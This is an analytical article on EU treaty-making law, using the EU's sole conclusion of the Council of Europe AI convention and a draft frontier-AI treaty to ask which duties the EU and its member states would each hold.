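# EU mixed agreements as a model for a frontier-AI treaty: who signs and who answers for compliance

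## How the EU and its member states make treaties

A mixed agreement is a treaty to which both the European Union (EU) and some or all of its 27 member states are parties, alongside at least one outside party. Cieśliński (2018), in *The Phenomenon of Mixed Agreements*, lists the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Kyoto Protocol on climate and the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements as examples. The EU and its members use this form because they divide the legal power to carry treaties out, and neither can always commit to a whole treaty alone. The same might well be true of a treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Europe could join such a treaty through a mixed agreement, through the EU alone, or through the member states alone. Which of these options are open depends first on the EU's constitutional law.

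### Powers that the member states conferred

That law is mainly in two founding treaties of equal rank. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (TEU) contains the principles and sets up the institutions. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) (TFEU) contains most of the detail.

Article 47 of the TEU gives the EU legal personality, so it can enter into treaties in its own name, as a state can. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had reached much the same result long before. Geradin, in *The external relations of the European Union and its Member States*, traces it to the AETR judgment of 1971, in which the Court held that the EU's predecessor could make binding arrangements with outside countries across the whole field of its objectives.

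A state can in principle make a treaty on any subject, but the EU's legal personality does not give it that power. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the TEU, the EU has only the competences (legal powers to act in a field) that its member states have conferred on it by treaty. The member states keep all other competences.

Some of those competences are exclusive, which means that only the EU may legislate, and member states may act only when the EU empowers them to or when they are implementing EU acts. Customs is an exclusive competence, so a shop that imports shoes from Vietnam pays the same tariff in Lisbon as in Helsinki, and neither Portugal nor Finland can change the rate. The TFEU also gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude certain treaties in fields that are not otherwise exclusive, chiefly where a treaty could affect common EU rules.

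In most fields, the EU and its member states share competence. Both may legislate, but the member states may do so only to the extent that the EU has not used its competence. In consumer protection, for example, EU law gives the buyer of a faulty washing machine a guarantee of at least two years, and a member state may grant a longer one. A protocol to the founding treaties limits how far the EU displaces its members when it does act. As Geradin points out, the EU uses its competence only over the elements that its act governs, not over the whole area.

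The member states kept some powers for themselves. Article 4 of the TEU makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", so Denmark alone decides, for example, how many officers its intelligence service employs.

A few fields fit none of these descriptions neatly. In education and industry the EU may support its members' policies but may not harmonise their laws. In research it may run its own programmes, but member states may still run theirs. The common foreign and security policy differs more, because governments decide almost everything by unanimity, the EU cannot legislate, and the Court of Justice has very little jurisdiction.

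### From mandate to conclusion

Four institutions take part in making an EU treaty. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, oversees how member states apply them, and represents the EU abroad except in foreign and security policy. Its members may not take instructions from any government. The Council, made up of one minister from each member state, passes laws together with the directly elected European Parliament and makes the main decisions on treaties. The Court of Justice makes the final rulings on what EU law means.

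Article 218 of the TFEU sets out the procedure, which begins when the Commission recommends that the EU open negotiations. The High Representative (the EU's chief diplomat) makes the recommendation instead if the planned treaty is exclusively or principally about foreign and security policy. The Council then decides whether to authorise the talks and names the negotiator. It may also issue negotiating directives (instructions on what to seek) and appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult during the talks.

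The governments therefore monitor the negotiator closely during the negotiation. Parliament has a weaker position at this stage, but the institutions must keep it fully informed throughout, and a 2010 framework agreement allows some of its members to attend as observers, as Mańko (2024) explains in *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*.

Once the negotiator has a text, the Council decides whether the EU will sign it. Signing does not yet bind the EU. Genini (2024), in *Breaking a Tradition*, describes signing as the formal validation of a text that the diplomats have settled. But the Council can agree at the same time to apply the treaty provisionally, before it enters into force.

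The next step involves Parliament, whose role in a treaty generally follows its role in making laws on the same subject, according to Mańko. Where Parliament legislates on an equal footing with the Council, the treaty needs its consent, and a refusal stops the EU from joining. Consent is also necessary for a treaty that creates its own institutional framework or has important consequences for the EU budget. In other cases Parliament only gives an opinion, and on a treaty purely about foreign and security policy it only has a right to information. The institutional framework alone would probably make consent necessary for a frontier-AI treaty with a standing inspection body.

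The last step is conclusion, the EU's equivalent of ratification, by which the Council definitively commits the EU to the treaty. The Council normally acts by qualified majority at every stage. The TEU defines this as at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The Council must act unanimously on a few kinds of treaty, including association agreements (broad partnerships with mutual rights and obligations) and treaties in fields where it would need unanimity to pass an internal law.

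Two further provisions of Article 218 matter for a technology that changes quickly. Before the EU concludes a treaty, any member state, the Council, the Commission or Parliament may ask the Court of Justice whether the text is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the treaty cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties. Late in a negotiation, that would be a serious obstacle. Where a treaty allows simplified amendments, the Council may also authorise the negotiator in advance to approve them for the EU, so a technical threshold could change without another round of signature and consent.

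Article 216 of the TFEU makes treaties that the EU concludes binding on its institutions and member states. So even if the EU signs alone, France and Poland must comply, but they owe that duty under EU law. Cieśliński adds that Article 216 gives an outside country no ground for a claim against a member state that fails to comply.

### When both sign

In a mixed agreement, the EU goes through all of these steps, and each participating member state also signs and ratifies under its own constitution. Van Der Loo and Wessel (2017), in *The non-ratification of mixed agreements*, distinguish bilateral from multilateral mixed agreements. The EU and its members appear together as one side in a bilateral agreement, such as one with Canada, while each is more clearly a party in its own right in a multilateral one. A worldwide AI treaty would be multilateral.

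Mixity is compulsory where part of the treaty lies outside EU competence, because the EU has no power to carry out that part and the member states must join for it. Mixity is optional, or "facultative" as the legal literature often calls it, where the Council chose joint participation even though the EU's exclusive and shared competences cover the whole text and it could have signed alone. If the whole text falls within exclusive competence, the member states have no grounds to join as parties.

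Juliane Kokott, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court of Justice, argued that even a minor provision within national competence "infects" the whole agreement and so makes mixity compulsory. Van Der Loo and Wessel note that the Court never explicitly accepted this. An older judgment is evidence against it. Portugal had challenged a cooperation agreement with India that touched on culture and tourism, which were then outside the EU's treaty-making powers. In 1996 the Court upheld the agreement without the member states as parties, because those subjects were ancillary to its main object. Cieśliński doubts that the same reasoning would extend far into politically sensitive fields, where governments fear losing influence. That doubt seems right for AI, because a duty to open a defence ministry's computing centre to foreign inspectors would be hard to describe as ancillary.

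Optional mixity has caused more confusion, some of it created by the Court of Justice of the European Union. In May 2017 the Court gave its opinion on a free trade agreement with Singapore. It found that the EU had exclusive competence over nearly all of the text, including transport, public procurement and sustainable development. The EU shared competence with the member states over portfolio investment, where the investor does not seek to influence the company's management, and over investor-state dispute settlement. According to the Court's press release, *The free trade agreement with Singapore* (2017), the EU and the member states could therefore conclude the agreement only by acting together.

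Read literally, this meant that shared competence alone was enough to require the member states to take part. The Court retreated from that reading later in 2017, in a judgment on the international rail convention COTIF. Leiden Law Blog's *Facultative Mixity* reports that the judges said they had only acknowledged the political fact that the Council had no majority for using the shared competence at EU level. If there is such a majority, the EU may act alone.

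Kokott came close to arguing that the EU must act alone whenever it can. She argued that the Council could not simply waive the EU's powers, especially where this would weaken the EU's voice abroad, and she later asked the Court at least to require objective reasons that judges could review. Her position has practical advantages, since negotiations involving so many governments are cumbersome and a large trading partner can press one member state for concessions. The argument against it is that national approval brings democratic control. The Court has not settled the question. In a 2018 case about marine protected areas in the Antarctic, it justified the member states' participation on a different ground, that excluding them would undermine the special status some of them hold under the Antarctic Treaty. Govaere (2019), in *'Facultative' and 'Functional Mixity'*, calls participation that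 rests on such outside constraints "functional mixity". The Council's choice is thus largely political, but related treaties can limit it.

The EU's recent trade agreement with Canada is mixed, while the one with Japan is not. The EU also concluded its wide-ranging post-Brexit agreement with the United Kingdom alone, although *To What Extent Does the Conclusion of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement...* (Pessotto, 2021) classes it as a case of optional mixity. The deadline of 31 December 2020 left no time for national ratifications.

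### Why the practice arose

Mixed agreements were in use before there were any rules about them. The first was the association agreement with Greece, which was signed on 9 July 1961 and entered into force on 1 November 1962, according to the WTO's record of the *EEC - Greece Association Agreement*. The founding treaty at the time did not contain the term "mixed agreement". The Treaty of Nice later required joint conclusion for agreements on trade in cultural, educational and health services, as Govaere notes, but the Treaty of Lisbon dropped the passage. The current treaties contain no general rule on when the EU and its member states should sign together.

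The early Community first used mixed agreements because it lacked the power to cover everything its outside partners wanted. Joint signature also means that nobody has to fix exactly where the EU's competence ends and that of its member states begins. Van Der Loo and Wessel count this among the advantages of mixed agreements, since it lets the EU go ahead with ambitious treaties without endless disputes over competence.

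But governments also like mixity because it keeps them visible abroad and because national ratification gives each of them a veto that qualified majority voting in the Council would deny. They can usually arrange it. Cieśliński describes member states demanding clauses on political dialogue, sometimes with no practical significance, because such clauses guaranteed their participation. In 2016, the Commission proposed the Canadian agreement as a mixed one for political reasons. The trade commissioner, Cecilia Malmström, said that the Commission considered the agreement to be within exclusive EU competence in law, but that "the political situation in the Council is clear".

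Van Der Loo and Wessel, writing in 2017, found 31 agreements signed as mixed since the Treaty of Lisbon entered into force in 2009. Pessotto argues that a lack of EU competence can no longer explain this practice, given how far that competence has grown. This argument is persuasive for trade agreements but less so for a treaty that reaches into national security, where the member states have conferred no competence on the EU. Yet Van Der Loo and Wessel observe that the EU alone concludes agreements under the common foreign and security policy, so a security purpose does not by itself make the member states parties.

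### What an AI treaty would add

A frontier-AI treaty might ask its parties to limit how much computation developers use to train a model, to report large training runs and serious incidents, to admit inspectors to laboratories and data centres, and to control where advanced chips go. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, already covers part of this. It sets rules for AI systems according to their risk and places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office supervises those providers, while national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. The Act does not cap the computation used for training, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

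Negotiators of a frontier-AI treaty must first settle whether the EU, its member states, or both will sign, and then who answers if Europe breaks its commitments. Treaty partners, meaning parties other than the EU and its members, never agreed to the EU's founding treaties, and Govaere stresses that the EU's internal division of competences does not bind them. If a developer in France trained a model beyond the agreed limit, after the Commission had set the rules and a French authority had failed to inspect, Japan would need to know whether to complain to France, the EU, or both.

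## When the EU must sign alone: the Council of Europe's AI convention

The EU has joined one treaty on AI so far, and it joined without its member states. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states best known for the European Court of Human Rights. All 27 EU member states belong to the Council of Europe, as do others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine, but it is not part of the EU and is a different body from the Council in which EU ministers vote.

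The convention is open to all 46 Council of Europe members, but none of the 27 EU member states has signed it, because the EU's ministers concluded that the EU had exclusive competence over the whole text. They relied on Article 3(2) of the TFEU, which gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude a treaty when an EU law provides for it, when the EU needs it to use one of its internal powers, or when concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Common rules are, roughly, the laws that the EU has already made, so new EU laws can extend this exclusive competence without any amendment to the founding treaties.

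### From lorry drivers to broadcasters

The Court of Justice devised this test in a dispute about lorry drivers. In 1962, five of the Community's six member states signed an agreement with other European countries on the work of crews in international road transport (ERTA, or AETR in French). Too few states ratified it, and negotiations on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969, while these continued, the Community adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later the Council nevertheless decided that the six states should finish the negotiations and become parties themselves, and the Commission sued the Council.

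The Council argued that the Community could make treaties only where its founding treaty expressly provided for them, and that the article on transport covered only internal measures. The Court of Justice (1971) held instead that the 1969 regulation had itself given the Community the power to make treaties on the same subject. Once common rules existed, the member states could no longer take on obligations to outside countries that affected those rules, "acting individually or even collectively". Otherwise France could promise Switzerland one limit on driving hours while Germany promised another, and the Community would no longer have a common rule.

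The Court agreed with the Commission on the principle but ruled against it. The negotiations had started before the regulation existed, and the Court thought that telling the other countries about a new division of powers so late might have wrecked the talks. It accepted that the six states had acted "in the interest and on behalf of the Community". So even in the judgment that created the rule, the Court let member states sign a treaty in a field where that power had passed to the Community.

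ERTA was an easy case in one respect, since the treaty and the regulation covered the same subject. In later cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how much overlap is enough. The most useful of these for AI is *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014, Case C-114/12), because it also concerned a planned Council of Europe convention. That convention was to protect broadcasters' "neighbouring rights", which Woods and Peers (2014) explain are rights in the broadcast signal itself, in addition to the rights in the programmes.

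In December 2011 the Council and the national governments had jointly authorised two negotiators. The Commission was to speak on matters within EU competence and the Council's presidency on matters within national competence, but the decision did not specify which matters fell into each category. The Commission asked the Court to annul it. Parliament supported the Commission, while the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom supported the Council.

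The Court annulled the decision. It held that a treaty may affect common rules if its commitments fall within an area that those rules already "largely" cover, even if the treaty neither fully coincides with EU law nor conflicts with it. The governments had pointed to the protocol under which EU action displaces the member states only over the elements that the EU's act governs. The Court replied that the protocol concerns shared competence and does not limit Article 3(2). A member state may therefore lose the power to make a treaty on some point while remaining free to pass a law on it.

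The Court found that the EU had exclusive competence even where EU law had gaps. EU law gave broadcasters control over the rebroadcasting of their programmes by wireless means only, and the convention might have extended that control to cable and the internet. Poland and the United Kingdom argued that EU law had set only a minimum. The Court held that extending the right would alter the scope of the EU rule, so the gap supported exclusive competence. It reasoned similarly about signals that a broadcaster sends before transmission, which EU law did not protect as such. The Council's side also suggested that the convention might require criminal penalties, but it produced no evidence, and the Court disregarded the point.

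However, the Court required a specific comparison between the planned treaty and existing EU law, and placed the burden of proof on whoever claims exclusive competence. It also kept an exception from a 1993 opinion. The EU does not have exclusive competence where its rules and the treaty both set only minimum requirements, since a state can comply with both by following the stricter one.

### The test applied to AI

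The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its terms are general. Each party must apply it to AI that public authorities use, or that companies use on their behalf. For other private companies, a party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Most duties require parties to "adopt or maintain measures" on matters such as transparency, equality, privacy and risk assessment. People must have access to a remedy if an AI system has violated their human rights. The convention sets no limit on computation and creates no inspectorate. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

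The case for exclusive competence first appeared in full in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which asked the Council to approve the EU's signature. The Commission began by arguing that the AI Act's common rules fully harmonise how AI systems are put on the EU market and used there, so member states generally cannot add rules of their own.

The Commission then compared the scope of the convention and the AI Act. Both take their definition of an AI system from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, apply in principle to public and private bodies, and leave out national security, defence and research. The Commission found that the convention's principles matched more detailed requirements in the Act, including those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency and complaints. The Act also has prohibitions and "high-risk" categories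 for uses of AI in justice and democracy. The Commission cited Case C-114/12 among other authorities and concluded that the EU should sign alone.

The final text is the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), and its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU act) are more qualified than those the Commission proposed. The Commission's draft stated that the scope of the convention "coincides" with that of the AI Act and other EU law. In recital 5 of the decision, the Council wrote that the two "coincide to a large extent". It also changed the description of the AI Act's rules from "fully harmonised" to "generally based on full harmonisation", and listed other relevant EU laws, including two directives against discrimination, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising.

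This claim is weaker than the Commission's, but it is enough under C-114/12, which requires only that EU rules largely cover the area. The Council could also combine several laws, because the Court had held that the EU's rules need not all be in one instrument. The Council concluded from the overlap that the convention may affect common rules, that the EU therefore has exclusive competence, and that "only the Union should become a party".

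Parliament consented in March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted the decision on 21 April. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Under Article 3 of the decision, the EU will implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. As with any treaty the EU concludes alone, the member states owe compliance to the EU, not to the treaty partners.

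### What the governments wanted in return

The Commission's 2024 proposal did not address voting rights. These mattered a great deal to the governments because the convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, which will recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments to it. If each party had one vote, the EU would have only one, the same as San Marino.

The Council had added a recital on the subject by the time it approved the signature in August 2024. According to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2024), 24 governments voted in favour and three abstained. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision* (2025), a text from July 2025, contains the same arrangement, and the 2026 decision repeats it word for word.

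Under recital 6, the EU will try to obtain 27 votes, one for each member state, when the Conference of the Parties negotiates its rules of procedure. The Commission would cast all 27, but only after "enhanced coordination" with the governments. The Council should be involved in forming every position, "whatever its nature". Under recital 7, each member state may send one representative to accompany the Commission in the EU delegation.

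Recital 4 also provides that the Commission should not discuss, or take any position on, AI activities related to the protection of national security, because the member states never gave the EU that responsibility. But the member states are not parties to the convention, so they cannot speak in their own right either. If Norway or Japan raised the subject at the Conference of the Parties, nobody there could answer for the EU or its member states.

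If the EU fails to get its 27 votes, under recital 6 the Commission should propose empowering the member states to join alongside the EU. Article 2(1) of the TFEU lets the EU empower them to act even where its competence is exclusive. Empowerment works much like a power of attorney, in that the EU keeps the competence. It has a forerunner in ERTA, where the six member states signed on the Community's behalf.

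The result would be a mixed agreement in form, with the member states joining to add votes. It would be neither a compulsory nor an optional mixed agreement in the usual sense, because the Council of the EU found that the whole text lies within exclusive EU competence.

Who decides whether to use the fallback is less clear than the recital suggests. In a statement attached to the 2024 decision, the Commission promised only to "consider other appropriate courses of action" if it did not obtain the votes, and reserved its right to choose what to propose. France replied, in effect, that it would hold the Commission to seeking the votes and, failing that, the empowerment. If the EU got neither, France would consider the EU's general interest badly defended and examine "all appropriate steps".

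The Commission has the stronger legal position. A recital gives reasons and does not by itself create a duty. In 2022 the Court of Justice also annulled the part of a Council decision that authorised member states to join the Geneva Act, a treaty that protects regional product names, alongside the EU. The Commission had proposed that the EU join alone. So the governments probably cannot authorise themselves to join a treaty if the Commission refuses to propose it.

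### Not in force, and no votes settled

All of this is still hypothetical, because the convention has not entered into force. It needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the convention's page in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified. Albania was the most recent to sign, in June.

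The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs to enter into force, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not one. By keeping its own 27 member states out, the EU has removed more than half of the states that could have supplied those three. They now have to come from the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. If the last ratification needed came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

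The Conference of the Parties would then have twelve months to adopt its rules of procedure, which it must do by consensus. The EU's number of votes is therefore still undecided, and may remain so until 2028.

Treaty partners might understandably object to giving the EU 27 votes. If all 21 signatories ratified and every state had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes and could win any simple majority alone. Consensus allows each of the other parties to block that arrangement. But the EU has some leverage because its member states could join the convention themselves. Article 30 leaves the convention open to every Council of Europe member, so treaty partners could not stop the 27 from joining once the EU had empowered them. The partners might then face 27 European votes anyway, with 27 separate delegations.

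The votes may also matter less than the governments' statements imply. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where all 27 EU member states already sit, and it takes effect only after every party has accepted it. The EU could therefore block any amendment by refusing to accept it, even if it had only one vote or none. It could still lose a vote on a recommendation about how to interpret the convention, which would be awkward for the AI Act but would not change the convention's text.

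### Was the Council right about exclusive competence?

The finding in recital 5 is the Council's own, and not every government agreed. When the Council approved the signature, Portugal stated for the record that the convention involved shared competences outside Article 3(2), particularly on matters that the AI Act excludes.

Portugal's main example was national security. The convention does not exempt security activities completely. A party need not apply the convention to them, but on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. If that understanding has any legal content, it concerns a matter that the member states have kept for themselves and that the AI Act does not touch. (How much content it has is a question about the reach of the security reservation generally.)

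A broader objection depends on how one defines the "area" that EU rules must largely cover. The AI Act covers most of it if the area is the regulation of AI systems, but the convention's stated aim is wider: to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 5 requires measures to protect the separation of powers and the independence of judges from misuse of AI. Article 20 is about digital literacy, which is partly a matter for schools, where the EU may not harmonise national laws. If the area is defined by the convention's aim, national constitutions govern much of it that EU legislation does not.

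The exception for minimum rules also helps Portugal's side a little. Article 22 of the convention allows any party to give wider protection, and the Commission described the convention as setting "a common minimum standard". The two anti-discrimination directives in recital 5 also set minimum rules. On equality, both the convention and EU law therefore appear to set only minimum standards, and a member state could in principle satisfy both. The exception does not work for most of the AI Act, because a law that fully harmonises a subject prevents member states from giving more protection as well as less.

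The proof of exclusivity is also thin. The Court asked for a specific analysis and put the burden of proof on whoever claims exclusivity. The Commission's memorandum compares the two texts theme by theme but does not go through the convention article by article, and Recital 5 is mostly a list of laws.

The argument for the finding is still stronger, at least under existing case law. The convention deals with judges, elections and equality only where AI systems affect them, and the AI Act regulates those systems directly, including many that courts and public authorities use. In C-114/12, the Court did not require full coverage, and it treated gaps that the treaty would fill as a reason for exclusivity. The practical reason behind ERTA also applies. The Conference of the Parties will issue recommendations on matters such as risk assessment and transparency. If Italy and Sweden could each take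 their own position there, they might support readings of the convention that conflict with the AI Act, which both must apply.

Portugal's point about security is harder to dismiss, because the EU cannot gain exclusive competence in an area where it has no common rules and no power to make any. The best answer is probably that the convention imposes no new security duties and only refers to duties that states already have. That answer is enough for this convention, but it would not work for a treaty that put new obligations on military or intelligence uses of AI.

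The Council seems to have anticipated this. In recital 8 it wrote that the division of competences for future agreements, "including in the area of AI", and for amendments to the convention "should be assessed in light of the specific features of each such instrument". This adds little legally, since C-114/12 already requires a specific analysis every time, but it makes it politically harder for the Commission to present the 2026 decision as a precedent for all AI treaties. The same recital adds that the member states must be able to keep playing a "direct and active role" in speaking for the EU.

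A frontier-AI treaty would need a new comparison with EU law, and the result would probably be different. The convention excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, whereas a limit on training would apply at that stage. The AI Act sets duties for the providers of the largest models but no ceiling on the computation they use, so the Commission could not rely on a matching EU rule. It could argue that a new ceiling would alter the scope of existing rules, as it successfully argued about cable and internet retransmission. The strength of that argument would depend on the particular duty, and it would be weakest for computing centres that belong to a ministry of defence.

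## Which duties of a frontier-AI treaty belong to the EU and which to its members

No treaty yet limits the training of AI models, so any test of how the EU and its members would divide the duties has to start from a draft. One of the most complete is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that fears human extinction if developers build superhuman AI with present methods. It has fifteen articles and a commentary. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are unwilling to sign such a text today, but the draft is useful for showing where the EU's competence ends because it contains duties of almost every kind, from controlling chip sales to carrying out military strikes.

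### A draft for states only

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Article IV of the draft bans training above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs below 10^22 operations need no permission, but a developer who wants to train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 must first report the plan and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

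These limits are low. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 operations by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), covers other proposals that would start regulating at thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25. The AI Act's stricter duties for models with "systemic risk" begin at 10^25.

Article V requires that any connected set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip) be housed in a declared facility, and that each party register all such clusters within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold but two years to reach the threshold for the ban, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

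Later articles deal with chip sales, checks on how owners use their chips, research, penalties, intelligence and the use of force. The parties are "States" throughout, so the EU could join only if negotiators added a clause allowing regional organisations to become parties.

### What national security leaves to the member states

Article 4(2) of the TEU requires the EU to respect essential state functions and leaves national security to the member states alone. Scher and colleagues justify their whole draft by a threat to everyone's life. A government could therefore argue that the entire treaty concerns national security and that the EU has no part in it.

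Nine governments made a similar argument in the CJEU's *La Quadrature du Net and Others*, decided in 2020. French and Belgian laws made telecoms companies keep records of whom every customer contacted, when and from where. The governments argued that the EU's directive on electronic privacy did not apply to these laws, because the laws were meant to protect national security, and intelligence work was for the member states alone.

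The Court disagreed and held that a security purpose by itself "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The directive excluded "activities of the State", but keeping the records was an activity of the companies, even though the state had ordered it. If a state intercepts communications itself and imposes no duties on companies, the directive does not apply, and national law governs most of the matter.

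The Court still ranked national security above fighting even serious crime. It described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. A government facing a genuine and serious threat of this kind could therefore order that everyone's records be kept for a limited time, but it had to justify the order under EU law.

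The case concerned national laws, but the same reasoning should apply to treaties. If the EU can regulate companies' conduct for security reasons, it can also make agreements about that conduct. In 2012, for example, it concluded an agreement with the United States, without its member states, on the use of airline passenger data against terrorism and serious crime. So a limit on what a commercial laboratory may train is not outside EU competence just because it is meant to prevent a catastrophe.

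Recent cases support the same conclusion. Elisa Eesti, an Estonian telecoms company, wanted to use Huawei equipment in its network. Advocate General Ćapeta advised that a member state may exclude a manufacturer's hardware as a security risk, but that the measure must be proportionate under EU law, according to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026). She relied on settled case law, including the recent *Protectus* judgment, as MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains.

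How much EU law covers also depends on the wording of each act. In 2006 the Court held that an older data-protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to a foreign government, because the directive excluded all processing for security purposes, whoever carried it out. The AI Act's exclusion of military and security systems is closer to that older wording. It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so the Act also does not cover a company that builds a system only for a defence ministry. EU lawmakers may have been free to write a narrower exclusion.

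The division between EU and member-state duties is hardest to determine where states and companies work together. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, which discusses governments' purchases of spyware and data-mining tools, calls the scope of EU law in this area "unclear and convoluted". A frontier-AI treaty would raise the same difficulty whenever an intelligence service rented chips in a commercial data centre.

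There is much less doubt that intelligence services' own activities fall outside EU competence. When a member of the European Parliament asked the Council about a "no-spying" agreement between the EU and the United States, the Council cited Article 4(2) and replied that it had not discussed the question because it fell outside its competence, according to the answer republished by IEU Monitoring.

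### Could foreign and security policy fill the gap?

Under Article 24 of the TEU, the EU's foreign and security policy covers "all questions relating to the Union's security", and Article 37 allows the EU to make treaties in this field. Together, these articles might seem to let the EU sign an arms-control treaty, including the parts that Article 4(2) appears to leave to its members.

That is doubtful. Member states attached a declaration to the Treaty of Lisbon that the common foreign and security policy does not affect their existing powers over their own foreign policy. The EU also cannot legislate under this policy. It could promise that a French military computing centre would stay within a training limit, but it could not pass a law requiring the centre to do so. The Court of Justice has very limited jurisdiction here and could do little to help.

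The EU's common foreign and security policy matters more for procedure, but its special voting rules do not apply to a treaty in which security is only incidental. In 2018 the Court annulled a Council decision under a partnership agreement with Kazakhstan because the Council had invoked the unanimity rule over a few general security clauses. A frontier-AI treaty aimed chiefly at commercial developers would probably fall under the ordinary rules, while one built around military deterrence might not.

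### Sorting the duties

The table sorts the duties by the provision that determines who holds the power over each one. It includes rules for models on the market, which a milder treaty would contain, although they are not a separate part of the draft.

| Duty (article of the draft) | What decides the competence | Who holds it | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for models on the market (none) | AI Act; Articles 114 and 3(2) TFEU | EU, exclusively for most rules | Very sure |
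| Training limits (IV) | Article 114 TFEU for companies; Article 4(2) TEU for the state's own security work | EU and member states share power over companies; member states for their own security work | Fairly sure that the EU may act; unsure whether its power is exclusive |
| Data-centre registration (V) | Article 114 TFEU; Article 346 TFEU for secret sites | Shared for commercial sites; member states for defence sites | Fairly sure |
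| Chip export controls (VI) | Article 207 TFEU; Dual-Use Regulation | EU, exclusively, with licensing by national authorities | Very sure of the competence; less sure how much room national controls have |
| On-site inspection (IV, VII, X) | The same provisions as for the site's registration | Shared for commercial sites; member states for defence sites | Fairly sure |
| Intelligence gathering (X) | Article 4(2) TEU | Member states | Almost certain |
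| Limits on research (VIII) | Articles 4(3) and 114 TFEU | Disputable | Unsure |
| Criminal penalties (IX) | Article 83 TFEU | EU may set minimum rules; member states prosecute | Fairly sure |
| Action against violators (XI, XII) | Article 215 TFEU for sanctions; Articles 4(2) and 42 TEU for force | EU for most economic sanctions; member states for force | Very sure about force; fairly sure about sanctions |

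**Training.** Article 114 of the TFEU allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. The EU can use this power to impose a ban. In 2004 the Court upheld the EU's ban on the sale of snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. But in 2000 the Court annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because Article 114 gives no general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must actually remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition.

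A training limit could probably pass that test. If Germany capped training at 10^24 operations and France did not, developers in France would have a large advantage, and the EU would have good reason to set one limit for both countries. The argument is weaker for a model that its developer never intends to sell or use commercially. The AI Act contains no training limit, so the EU does not clearly have exclusive competence yet, but it could settle the matter by adopting a limit before the treaty talks.

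**Registration and inspection.** EU law already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, and exempts those that serve only defence or civil protection. The draft treaty would cover much smaller sites, since its threshold is 16 H100s, which draw roughly 20 kilowatts with their servers. It also has no defence exemption. Article VII allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites, but the parties must still declare those sites.

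The EU could not make that promise for its members. Under Article 346 of the TFEU, no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. So even if the EU signed alone, Italy could refuse to tell the EU where its defence ministry keeps its chips.

The number of parties would also affect how many inspections Europe could face. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at 24 hours' notice) a year in each party's territory. The limit would be 20 for the whole EU if the EU were the only European party, but 540 if the 27 member states joined separately. The draft has no rule for this, so negotiators would have to decide which limit they wanted.

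**Chips.** The EU's claim is strongest over exports, because trade policy is an exclusive EU competence. Germany once refused to let a manufacturer export an industrial furnace to Libya, and argued that the refusal was a matter of foreign policy and security. In *Werner* (1995), the Court held that export controls on goods with both civil and military uses belong to trade policy even when their purpose is security. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation now governs such exports.

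Export control is more national in practice than the law suggests. Member states issue the licences, and the regulation lets them control additional goods on grounds such as public security. In *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security*, Calcara and Meyers (2026) name the Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania among the states with their own lists, and find that governments' responsibility for security hinders a common system. The United States pressed the Dutch government, not the Commission, for tighter controls on ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

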